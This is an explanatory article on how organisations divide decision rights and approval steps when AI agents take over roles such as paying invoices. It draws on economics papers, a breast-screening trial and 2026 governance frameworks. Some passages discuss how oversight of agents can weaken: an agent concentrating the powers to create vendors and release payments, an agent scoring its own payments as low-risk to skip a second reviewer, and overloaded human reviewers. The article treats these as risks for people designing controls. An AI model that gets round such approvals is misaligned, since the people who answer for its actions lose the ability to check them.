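# Decision rights and approval steps in teams of humans and AI agents

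## How organisations divide the power to decide

A decision right is the recognised power to make, approve or block a given kind of decision in an organisation. Companies and public agencies seldom give one person all the rights over a large decision. One person proposes an action, another agrees to it, a third carries it out and an auditor reviews it later. Approval steps between these stages stop an action from going ahead until a designated person or system agrees. The people who designed these arrangements assumed that other people would fill every role. Companies are now giving some of the roles to AI agents, which reopens the question of what each role was for.

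### One payment, from proposal to audit

In a hypothetical but typical purchase, a manufacturer buys $400,000 worth of machine parts. A plant engineer writes the request and picks a supplier. The operations director, who holds the budget, signs the purchase order. Weeks later, a clerk at the loading dock counts and inspects the parts and writes a receiving report. When the invoice arrives, accounts payable compares it with the order and the receiving report to check that quantities, grades and unit prices agree. The engineer's department confirms that it got what it ordered. A finance officer authorises the payment, the bank moves the money, and an auditor later reviews the file.

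GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the audit office of the US Congress, describes much the same sequence in federal agencies and explains how two signatures on the same invoice certify different things. The unit that ordered or received the goods gives administrative approval, normally after checking that they arrived and met the specification. A certifying officer authorises the payment and must first determine that the law permits it, that the budget line has money left for this purpose, that the goods conform to the order, that the earlier approvals exist and that the sums are right. In some circumstances the officer is personally liable for a payment that should not have been made.

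The standard vocabulary for all this comes from two financial economists. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided the decision process into four steps:

- **Initiation** is the generation of proposals for using resources and structuring contracts. Here it is the engineer's request.
- **Ratification** is the choice of which proposals to carry out: the director's signature on the order and, later, the finance officer's authorisation.
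- **Implementation** is the execution of what someone has ratified, such as placing the order or sending the transfer.
- **Monitoring** is the measurement of how well the people who decide have performed, together with the rewards that follow. The audit belongs here, and so does the director's next pay review.

The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, so the two economists group these steps as *decision management*. They group ratification and monitoring as *decision control*. A long process like the payment goes through the cycle more than once, because the order and the transfer each need someone to propose them and someone to approve them.

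According to the paper, management and control are kept apart because the person making a decision may not bear the loss. The engineer is spending the shareholders' money, so they lose out if the parts cost too much or the supplier is the engineer's cousin. Separation means that no individual holds exclusive management and control rights over the same decision, though the same person may propose one purchase and ratify another. The owner of a small workshop doesn't need this separation, because the owner covers any mistakes with their own money and has most of the relevant knowledge. In a large firm, knowledge is scattered and hard to pass on, so it makes sense to let the engineer propose purchases, but it is risky to let the engineer approve them as well.

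Fama and Jensen found the pattern in corporations, large professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits, and even in the auditors' rule that whoever sends out the bills should not receive or record the customers' payments. They argue that because organisations that separate the functions persist, the benefits of separation must outweigh its drawbacks. This is decent support for the general pattern, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular signature in a particular company is useful, because a firm can survive with many useless ones.

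The current rules for US agencies divide duties in a similar way. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* ask managers to consider separating authority, custody and accounting, but note that two employees acting together can get around the separation. Where an office has too few people to split the duties, managers must design another control to cover the risk.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

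A person with the right to approve decisions may also have little control over them in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior learns what the possible projects are worth with probability *E*, and a subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If the superior knows, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, because this is better than choosing blind as long as their interests overlap at all. The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose a finance officer looks properly into one payment in five, and the clerks who prepare the files know them well nine times in ten. The clerks then decide 72% of the cases, although the rules give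 them no right to decide any. Approving the clerks' suggestions without checking them is the best the officer can do with what she knows, and it becomes more common when she is overloaded or decisions are urgent. Her loss of control also has a benefit, since subordinates work harder to find good proposals when their proposals tend to be approved.

Many organisations record formal authority in a responsibility matrix, often called a RACI chart. The chart is a grid of tasks and roles, and the letter in each cell shows a role's part in a task. *Responsible* people do the work, the *accountable* person answers for the result and signs it off, *consulted* people give an opinion, and *informed* people are told about progress. For a payment, accounts payable might be responsible, the finance officer accountable, an engineer consulted and the treasury informed. A common rule allows only one accountable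 person per task. The chart doesn't record how closely that person checks the result before signing it off.

### What an AI agent can take over

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions with tools, with limited human involvement. An agent may hold credentials that let it move money, whereas a chatbot only drafts the payment instruction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a refund to distinguish three events that it says need separate controls. A language model produces the text "process the refund", which is only information. A planning component adopts that text as its next step, which is a decision. A tool then runs with credentials that can move money, which is an action. The paper holds that a system which passes the model's text straight to the tool as a command "has no governance at all". In the older vocabulary, such a system goes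 from initiation to implementation without ratification.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) points out that the classic theories of decision rights largely predate modern AI and do not include an AI model as a decision-maker. Even so, the four steps sort the products fairly well.

Some agents only carry out decisions that people have made. In October 2026 the card network Visa and the billing firms BILL and Billtrust announced a pilot in which an agent pays invoices through suppliers' websites after the buyer has approved them (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*). The agent carries instructions on what to pay and how, along with a digital stand-in for the customer's payment details, and no human needs to authenticate the transfer itself, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing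 firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026).

*AI Agent Completes B2B Supplier Payment in Visa and LianLian Trial* (Grant, 2026) describes a trial in Greater China that July in which the agent also handled earlier steps in the purchase. Within set spending and approval limits, it worked out what the purchase required, suggested and compared suppliers, placed the order and paid, combining the engineer's and the bank clerk's jobs in one workflow.

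A person can ratify a whole class of an agent's decisions in advance. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a product whose agents match invoices to purchase orders, pay the invoices, reconcile the accounts and ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. Nobody has to ratify each payment within those limits, because whoever set them has already ratified all such payments without seeing any of them.

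In this group, monitoring by agents is still only a proposal. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes audit agents that produce findings and executive agents that respond by changing policies and tool permissions. Where required, people would ratify decisions to accept the remaining risk.

So an agent can technically fill any of the four places. The payment examples are launches and pilots, mostly described by the vendors themselves. They show that agents can do the work, but not how often it goes wrong. Demand is also uneven. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) reports that small businesses were more interested in AI that tracks their bills than in AI that pays them.

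Problems arise when one agent holds several roles. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an AI that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can undo decades of financial controls by concentrating these powers in a single identity. An owner-run workshop also concentrates power in this way, but the owner's own money is at stake.

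### What changes in the payment

Adding an agent to the manufacturer's purchasing and accounts departments increases the number of proposals. The engineer compared only three suppliers because comparing thirty would have taken a week. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) counts this among the attractions of AI for managers, since AI can propose actions that would otherwise take a lot of work to find. But the finance officer has no more time to review them. If she used to spend six minutes on each of 40 payments a day, the work took four hours. With 400 payments, the same four hours leave 36 seconds for each. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *E* has dropped while her signature looks the same as before, so real authority can pass to an agent without anyone changing a rule.

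Agents also speed up execution. In the process that GAO's guide describes, a signed form went to the Treasury or a separate disbursing unit before any money left. That delay can incidentally give the dock clerk time to report that a crate is short. An agent can pay within a minute of approval, at any hour. GAO's standards distinguish preventive controls, which act before an unwanted event, from detective controls, which find it afterwards, and a detective control's effectiveness depends on how promptly the correction follows. If the money leaves at once, the organisation has to either check faster afterwards or rely more on the prior approval, for which the approver has 36 seconds.

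The agent also cannot be responsible in the way the finance officer is. Monitoring, as Fama and Jensen define it, includes rewards, and their theory relies on pay, dismissal and reputation to keep people careful. An agent has no salary or career to lose and cannot be held personally liable. A company can correct an agent, restrict it or switch it off, but the agent does not suffer these as sanctions. GAO's guide said of an earlier wave of automation that new technology may change how certifying officers operate but not their basic responsibilities. By that logic, an agent can appear in the responsibility matrix as *responsible* but never as *accountable*. The accountable cell needs an accountable owner, a named person who answers for the agent's results and can change or withdraw its mandate (the actions it may take without asking). Even then, the owner has only partial control. Park observes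 that managers remain responsible for decisions even though the vendor of a commercial model has already shaped which recommendations it can produce.

Separation protects against error and outside deception as well as conflicts of interest, so agents still need it, though perhaps less than people do. The conflict of interest behind the 1983 theory looks weaker for agents, which have no relatives among the suppliers and take no kickbacks. But most items on the certifying officer's checklist concern legality, quantities, prices and missing paperwork, which honest people also get wrong. Grant also expects criminals who now deceive employees to adapt their methods to agents.

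### Where the people stand

People can take up different positions around an agent, and much confusion comes from calling all of them "human oversight".

In per-action approval, a person approves or refuses each action just before the agent takes it. Aion, a finance platform for growing businesses, sells an agent that works this way. According to AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026), someone with approval rights has to sign in to approve each payment, submission, signature and message, and typing "yes" into the chat does not count as approval.

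A person may instead watch while the agent works and step in when something looks wrong. The finance officer would see a running list of outgoing payments and could hold one or stop the agent. Payments now go through by default unless the officer steps in. This works only if someone is watching and can stop a payment before it completes. With instant payments, watching is of little use unless the company adds a delay.

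A person can also set limits beforehand and review the results afterwards. For example, they might allow payments to certain suppliers up to a set amount, then examine all or some of the payments at the end of the month. This arrangement is much older than AI agents. GAO's guide dates statistical sampling of invoices in the US government to the 1960s. By 2000, agencies could examine a random sample of invoices below $2,500 if the cost of doing so, plus the projected losses from errors in the unexamined invoices, was less than the cost of examining them all. Under a procedure called fast pay, they could also pay invoices of up to $25,000 before verifying receipt, if distance and poor communications made earlier proof impractical. The supplier needed a good record with the agency and had to agree to repair, correct or replace anything that did not conform. Agencies thus gave up checking every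 payment in advance where mistakes were small or where someone had promised to correct them. The $400,000 order would have been too large for either procedure.

A company can also mix the positions within one payment. In the Visa pilot, the buyer approves the invoice but nobody approves the transfer, so whether "a human approves the payment" is true depends on which step is meant. Companies also need to distinguish between steps when they remove approvals. The director's signature, the dock clerk's report and the finance officer's authorisation each did a different job, so a company that drops one has to ask what it did and what can do that job instead.

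## What an approval step catches, and when a second one can go

A reviewer can go wrong by approving a bad proposal or by refusing a good one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure combines these errors. It compares two extreme arrangements. In a *hierarchy*, approvals are in series, and a proposal goes ahead only if every reviewer agrees. In a *polyarchy*, they are in parallel, and one reviewer's agreement is enough. The approvals for the manufacturer's machine parts were in series, because the finance officer would not pay without the director's signature on the order. If the engineer could take a refused request to a second budget holder, the two budget holders' approvals would be in parallel.

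### Approvals in series and in parallel

Suppose a reviewer approves a good proposal with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with probability *p*₂. A reviewer who is any use has a higher *p*₁ than *p*₂. If *n* equally able reviewers judge independently, the shares that get through are:

- in series, *p*₁ⁿ of the good proposals and *p*₂ⁿ of the bad ones;
- in parallel, 1 − (1 − *p*₁)ⁿ of the good proposals and 1 − (1 − *p*₂)ⁿ of the bad ones.

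Adding a reviewer in series, so that every reviewer must approve, stops more bad proposals but also more good ones. Adding one in parallel, so that any one reviewer's approval is enough, lets more of both through.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are harmful. Each reviewer misses 20% of the harmful ones (the miss rate, *p*₂) and wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones. Both percentages are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured rates for people approving agents' actions.

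| Arrangement | Harmful proposals let through (of 100) | Good proposals refused (of 9,900) | Files read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 495 | 10,000 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree | 4 | 965 | 19,425 |
| Three reviewers, all must agree | 1 | 1,412 | 28,364 |
| Two reviewers, one is enough | 36 | 25 | 10,575 |
| Two reviewers, a third decides if they disagree | 10 | 72 | 20,973 |

Requiring a second signature cuts the number of harmful proposals that get through from 20 to 4. The second reviewer receives the 9,425 proposals that the first reviewer approved, and only 20 of them, or one in 471, are harmful. She stops 16 of those, along with 470 good proposals, so about 97% of her refusals are mistakes. She could easily conclude that refusing is rarely worth the argument.

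The last row of the table is a committee of three. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the model to committees that pass a proposal if at least *k* of *n* members agree. Simple majority is the best rule when members are equally prone to both errors and a proposal picked at random would break even on average. If the average proposal would lose money, the committee should require a larger majority. With the numbers above, the committee of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer but requires about twice as much reading.

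An AI model can replace one of the first two reviewers. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a person and a model judge each case independently, and a second person decides only when they disagree. If the model were as accurate as the human reviewers and its errors were unrelated to theirs, people would read 10,973 files instead of 20,973 for the same result. The organisation can also pick a model that tends to make the kind of error that does less harm.

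### When reviewers make the same mistakes

These figures all assume that one reviewer's errors have nothing to do with another's. Often they do. If two reviewers each have miss rate *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss a harmful proposal is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the joint miss rate for independent reviewers, and the second is the covariance of the two reviewers' misses. With *m* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. Out of 100 harmful proposals, two reviewers then let through 12 instead of 4, and the second reviewer adds 8 catches instead of 16. At *ρ* = 1 she adds none, because she misses exactly what the first reviewer missed.

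Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if the reviewers never talk to each other, because some harmful proposals are harder to spot than others. Suppose everyone catches two thirds of the harmful proposals, and each reviewer misses the remaining third 60% of the time. Each reviewer then misses 20% overall, but two reviewers who have never met will both miss 12%, which means their errors have a correlation of 0.5. An invoice with a well-forged receiving report belongs in the hard third, and a second finance officer who reads the same file will probably believe the forgery too.

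*Decision System Engineering* (2026) adds shared error to the Sah and Stiglitz model by giving evaluators a bias that may be correlated among them. When the bias is zero, the equations reduce to the original ones. In this version, the shared error depends on which evaluators work together, so an organisation has some control over it, for instance by pairing people with different training or giving them different evidence. Adding a second AI agent to check the first may not help much if both run on the same model.

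The correlation can be negative when each reviewer tends to catch what the other misses. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, together they would catch everything at *ρ* = −0.25. No real pair is likely to be that complementary, but a dock clerk who counts crates and a finance officer who checks the budget come closer to it than two finance officers do. The number of signatures may therefore be a poor measure of protection, because two checks of different things can catch more than three checks of the same thing.

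Few companies know either *m* or *ρ* for their own approval steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends planting known errors among the items sent for approval and measuring how many the human overseers catch. A company that shows the same planted errors to both reviewers separately could also estimate the correlation by counting how many both miss. It would need a fair number of errors of the kinds that matter, because obvious ones would make the reviewers look better than they are.

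A team could also spend the second reviewer's hours on a longer first review. If taking twice as long over each file cut the first reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 12%, that reviewer would catch as much as two reviewers who each miss 20% and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Whether extra time has this effect depends on the work. It won't help with the forged report if nothing in the file reveals the forgery.

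### What a review has to save

An approval step pays when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the combined cost of the review, the delay and the good proposals it wrongly refuses. Most of this rule falls out of the profit formula in the 1988 paper, which counts the gain from accepted good projects, the loss from accepted bad ones and the cost of evaluation. Subtracting the profit without review from the profit with it, and adding a charge for delay, gives the condition

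share harmful × share of those caught × loss from each > cost of review and delay + share good × share of those refused × cost of each refusal.

For a step that follows another, the shares are calculated from only the files that reach it. Later steps are harder to justify because earlier reviewers have already removed most of the harm.

To continue the example, suppose reading and delaying a file costs $8, and each good proposal a reviewer refuses costs $100 in rework. The first reviewer costs $129,500 and stops 80 harmful proposals, so the step saves money if a harmful proposal loses the company more than about $1,600 on average. The second reviewer costs $122,400 but stops only 16 more, so the average loss must be above roughly $7,700 for that step to save money, or $15,300 if the correlation between the two reviewers' misses is 0.5. For a third independent reviewer, it must be more than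 $36,000. A manufacturer could therefore sensibly require two signatures on machine parts and one on office chairs.

Sah and Stiglitz proved more generally that better proposals or more expensive reviews reduce the best number of levels in a hierarchy. This matters for agents because they may get better at the work. If only 10 of the 10,000 proposals were harmful, the second reviewer would save money only if each harmful one lost the company more than about $77,000. A company that sees its agent's error rate fall therefore has a good reason to drop an approval step. But it may also trust the agent with larger sums, which would increase the loss from each error. It would then have to redo the calculation, because a more accurate agent doesn't always need less checking.

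Delay deserves more attention than the $8 alone would justify. The 1988 paper points out that waiting reduces the value of accepted projects and that a competitor may get there first. It adds that a committee whose members evaluate at the same time avoids the delays of a hierarchy, where each level waits for the one below. Simultaneous reviewers spend some time on proposals that a colleague would have refused, but little time is wasted when nearly all proposals are good. In the example, two reviewers working at the same time read 20,000 files, only 3% more than they would in sequence.

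Waiting times also grow when an agent makes proposals faster than people can read them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and tracking how long proposals have been waiting. If the load exceeds that maximum, the company has to slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Otherwise the reviewers will be as rushed as the finance officer with 36 seconds for each payment, and the miss rate in the calculation will no longer be accurate.

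**Choosing which cases to review.** So far each reviewer has looked at everything that arrived. If a system can say how likely it is to be right, people can review only the doubtful cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads figures off financial documents. Let *q* be the probability that a field is correct, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of review and *r* the probability that the field is still wrong after review. Accepting the field at once has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*, while reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore the better choice if and only if

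*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

If a review costs $5 and leaves 2% of fields wrong, a company should review a field where an error would cost $500 whenever the software is less than 97% likely to be right. If an error would cost $50, the threshold falls to 88%. If it would cost $5, a review is never justified, because checking the field costs as much as getting it wrong. A single cutoff for all fields, such as "people check everything below 95% confidence", will therefore generally be too strict for some and too lax for others. The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. If the software misreads a figure but gives it a 99% chance of being right, any threshold below 99% will let the error through without review.

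**Errors that spread.** An agent's actions often depend on each other more than the fields of a document do. It may enter a wrong supplier address on Monday and send six payments to it by Friday. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a conceptual model in which the harm from an unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews, because errors propagate through them. Without propagation, the best policy would be to review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. With propagation, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the average one isn't worth a review. In the paper's example, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The paper doesn't estimate these numbers from data, and its formula overstates the benefit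 of review by treating every reviewed action as safe. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it is a reason not to go straight from reviewing everything to reviewing nothing.

### A trial that replaced the second reader

The best randomised evidence on removing a second human check comes from breast cancer screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German version, where the two radiologists read independently and a consensus conference may follow. If the proposal is to send someone home because their mammogram shows no sign of cancer, the two readers act roughly as approvals in series. A missed cancer is then a harmful proposal that got through, and a needless recall for more tests is a good proposal that someone refused.

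The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this double reading with a cheaper arrangement. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites either to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the second arrangement worked:

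1. A commercial AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The top score covered 7.2% of examinations.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the system also marked suspicious findings on the image. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but their instructions were to switch on the marks only after reading the images themselves.
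4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman, with a consensus meeting of two radiologists for difficult cases.

The system failed to analyse 342 examinations, and those went back to the standard procedure.

The AI-supported group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group, which used double reading. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the control group, with almost identical numbers of false positives (772 and 765). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the difference in detection was at first just short of statistical significance, with 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without in an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 participants.

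Detection is an incomplete test of a screening procedure, since it says nothing about the cancers that nobody found. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

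| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of these cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared.

The trial showed that AI-assisted screening was non-inferior on interval cancers, but it did not establish a reduction. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and the upper limit of 18% is just inside that margin. Many accounts of the trial nevertheless reported a 12% reduction. Science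 Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), for example, said that AI-assisted screening had "achieved" it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of the gain comes from finding additional cancers at screening, not from a matching fall in the cancers that surfaced later. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening and, going by the published rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have appeared only in a later screening round, and some might never have caused trouble. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, which makes the second possibility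 less worrying. Longer follow-up would help distinguish the two.

The trial changed two things together, which is a bigger problem for anyone using it to argue for dropping signatures. It removed the second radiologist from most cases, and it gave the remaining one a risk score and, for the higher scores, marks on the image. No group had a single radiologist without AI, so the trial didn't measure what happens when an organisation simply removes the second reader. Its result supports replacing a second reader with this particular software.

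The score also influenced the readers, as the researchers intended. They hoped radiologists would raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk and overlook less when they knew it was high-risk. This deliberately makes the human's judgement depend on the machine's. It works well when the score is right, but a wrongly low score nudges the single reader towards the same mistake.

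The retrospective Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* suggests where such mistakes occur. It tested the version of the software that the Swedish trial used. That version gave the top score to 87% of the cancers detected at screening but only 45% of the interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to about 94% and left the second unchanged. Some interval cancers are probably invisible at screening, so no reader could have caught them. Even so, the software was much better at flagging the cancers that radiologists found than the ones they did not find. Under the Swedish routing, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single reader.

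### Going further than one reader

In a Spanish trial, no radiologist read the examinations that AI classified as low-risk. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared this strategy with ordinary double reading, applying both in parallel to the examinations of 31,301 women. The AI strategy counted a low-risk classification as a normal result, and two radiologists with AI support read the remaining examinations. It reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. It also recalled 14.8% more women and failed the test of non-inferiority on that outcome. The increase came from standard digital mammography, while recalls stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which takes three-dimensional images.

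This is decent evidence that the approach is feasible, though weaker than MASAI's evidence on missed cancers. The design was paired rather than randomised, and its primary outcomes were workload, detection and recalls, none of which would reveal a cancer that both strategies missed.

British researchers tried a different substitution, with AI as the second of two readers. According to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*, the AI identified more invasive cancers and reduced false positives, but a third expert had to settle disagreements more often than when both readers were human. This extra arbitration offset part of the saved work. It isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a second reader whose errors are less correlated with the first's can be expected to disagree more often. But a company can't estimate the savings by counting the reviewers it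 has removed.

### What carries over to AI agents

Routing by risk carries over best. In MASAI, 93% of examinations were in the groups that normally got one reader, and by the trial's standard the overall procedure was still no worse than double reading. An organisation that requires two signatures on everything could try requiring the second only for the riskiest proposals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends going further with agents, letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, or in which the system has low confidence.

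The radiologists' freedom to disagree with the software also seems worth copying. Their instructions were to recall women in the extra-high-risk group, roughly the top 1% of scores, unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 38.9% of these women. If they had followed the flag every time, they would have recalled several hundred more, and the false-positive rates would probably not have stayed equal. An approver who has to justify every disagreement with the system's recommendation may not disagree often.

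Other features of the trial are hard to reproduce. The AI did one narrow job, scoring an image that it had no part in making. If an agent rates the risk of its own payments, a misunderstanding that leads to a bad payment can also lead to a low risk score, which lets the payment skip the second reviewer. A company would do better to route payments based on facts the agent can't influence, such as the amount, whether the supplier is new and whether the bank can reverse the transfer.

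The outcomes could also be checked, because Sweden's cancer registry showed within about two years which women had been wrongly cleared. Some business errors also come to light, as when a supplier complains about a missing payment. Others, like an inflated price or a poor choice of supplier, may never be noticed. In those cases, a company that drops an approval step will see the savings but won't be able to measure the losses.

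The trial also needed many similar cases, about 100,000 women, to rule out a 20% rise in a rare outcome. A finance department might process that many similar invoices, but hardly any organisation makes that many acquisitions or legal settlements, and an agent that its developers update every few months will have changed before the data are in. Fraudsters, unlike tumours, can also adapt to the screening procedure. One who learns that payments below $10,000 get only one reviewer can send invoices for $9,900.

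Finally, at least one radiologist read every image in MASAI, including those with the lowest scores. The trial cut the number of human checks on most cases from two to one. Many plans for AI agents would cut it from one to none. In the worked example, removing the second reviewer lets 16 more harmful proposals through, and then removing the first lets through another 80.

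## Assigning decisions to people, to agents or to both

A company can weigh the cost of a review against the loss it prevents only for one kind of decision at a time. Before giving work to an agent, it therefore needs to know which decisions the work contains and who makes them now. Two documents from 2026 describe how to sort this out: MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June briefing from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, and IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Between them they cover six steps. For the manufacturer that buys machine parts, the steps might go like this:

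1. List the decisions. "Purchasing" is too broad to assign, so the list needs entries such as adding a supplier, choosing a supplier for an order, changing a supplier's bank details and paying an invoice that matches its order. Decisions that the law reserves for people drop out here.
2. Rate each decision by how likely a mistake is, what it would cost and how hard it would be to undo. Changing bank details takes a minute and little judgement, but a mistake can send $400,000 to a thief.
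3. Split the decision into parts. To choose a supplier, someone sets the criteria, someone compares the offers, someone commits the company and someone later checks whether the parts were any good.
4. Assign each part to a person, an agent or both. The agent might compare offers against the engineer's criteria, while the director still commits the money.
5. Name an owner who answers for the results.
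6. Write the limits into the agent's permissions, so that the payment system refuses an order above the limit whatever the agent attempts.

### Ambiguity and risk

MIT CISR rates decisions on two dimensions. *Ambiguity* describes how clearly the data determine the answer. It is low for repeatable, predictable decisions and high where several interpretations are reasonable. *Risk* describes the consequences of a wrong decision, including how hard they are to reverse. Each dimension has two levels, which gives four types of decision.

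The briefing also divides every decision into three parts. *Framing* defines the problem, the assumptions, the constraints and what would count as success. *Acting* covers gathering information, weighing options, recommending or authorising an action and carrying it out. *Learning* means monitoring the outcomes, holding someone accountable for them and improving how the company decides next time. The AI Decision Matrix combines the two schemes:

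| Type of decision | Framing | Acting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (low ambiguity, low risk) | People set the rules in advance | AI | AI, with a human process owner watching for patterns |
| Consequential (low ambiguity, high risk) | People set the risk tolerance, trade-offs and guardrails | AI, with people monitoring and handling exceptions | A human risk owner with authority to change the AI |
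| Exploratory (high ambiguity, low risk) | People and AI together, revising as they go | AI, with people monitoring | The people or teams who use the AI |
| Strategic (high ambiguity, high risk) | Executive sponsors | People, with support from AI | Executive sponsors |

One New Zealand, a telecoms company that had more than fifty agents running in early 2026, supplies an example of each type.

One routine case is building customer segments for marketing campaigns. An agent turns a marketer's request into a database query, which has cut the time needed to build a segment by 60%. Marketing teams still review the segments before launching a campaign, but may give the agent more freedom as they gain confidence in it.

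Acting on a customer's behalf, for instance by upgrading a phone plan, counts as consequential. The right answer is usually clear, but errors are serious. The company's leaders decided that it must never get a customer's price wrong, and they use this rule to decide which interactions to automate and which need a person. New agents start with small groups of customers. Agents now resolve more than 60% of customers' questions in the company's app.

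Generating marketing ideas is exploratory. The agents produce campaign concepts and content, and the marketing team picks what fits the brand.

The strategic case is balancing demand and capacity in the network. Fifteen agents analyse network data, other agents combine their findings, and a "power supervisor" agent recommends how to manage power use. People lead this decision because it involves trading off reliability and customer experience against cost. But the company has gradually let the network agents do more without human involvement, so a "human-led" decision can include many smaller decisions that agents make on their own.

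The matrix comes from 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The researchers didn't compare outcomes between companies that assign decisions this way and companies that don't. The One New Zealand account relies on an interview with its chief AI and data officer and on material the company approved. The 60% time saving doesn't measure whether the agent picked the right customers. The matrix is a sensible way to organise a discussion, but there is no evidence yet that it reduces mistakes.

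It is also circular in a way that could mislead a company considering dropping an approval step. Marketing ideas count as low-risk because people can correct mistakes before they do any damage, so the risk rises without that check. One New Zealand's marketing teams are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which MIT CISR describes as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions. A company therefore can't use a low-risk rating that depends on human review to justify removing that review. It should rate the decision as if the agent's output went straight to the customer or the bank.

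Another problem is that "acting" includes both recommending and authorising. A company that assigns all of it to an agent merges proposal with approval, which Fama and Jensen's scheme keeps apart. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026), a conceptual paper about research teams, is more precise and treats authority as specific to each action, so different participants may have permission to propose, execute, approve or stop. A critic agent, for example, may spot a problem without having the authority to halt the work. The manufacturer would do well to split "acting" into these separate permissions before assigning it.

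### Where Singapore's framework puts the approvals

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the framework at Davos in January 2026, according to her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA separates the impact of a failure from its likelihood. The impact depends on how much error the task tolerates, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether someone can undo the changes. A failure is more likely if the agent chooses its own steps or receives outside data, if the task is complex, or if a vendor runs the agent with little transparency. The MIT matrix leaves out some of these factors. For example, paying a matched invoice is equally clear-cut and equally costly to get wrong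 whether the agent reads only internal records or also opens suppliers' emails, but criminals can deceive the second agent much more easily.

The framework recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
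- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- points that users choose themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

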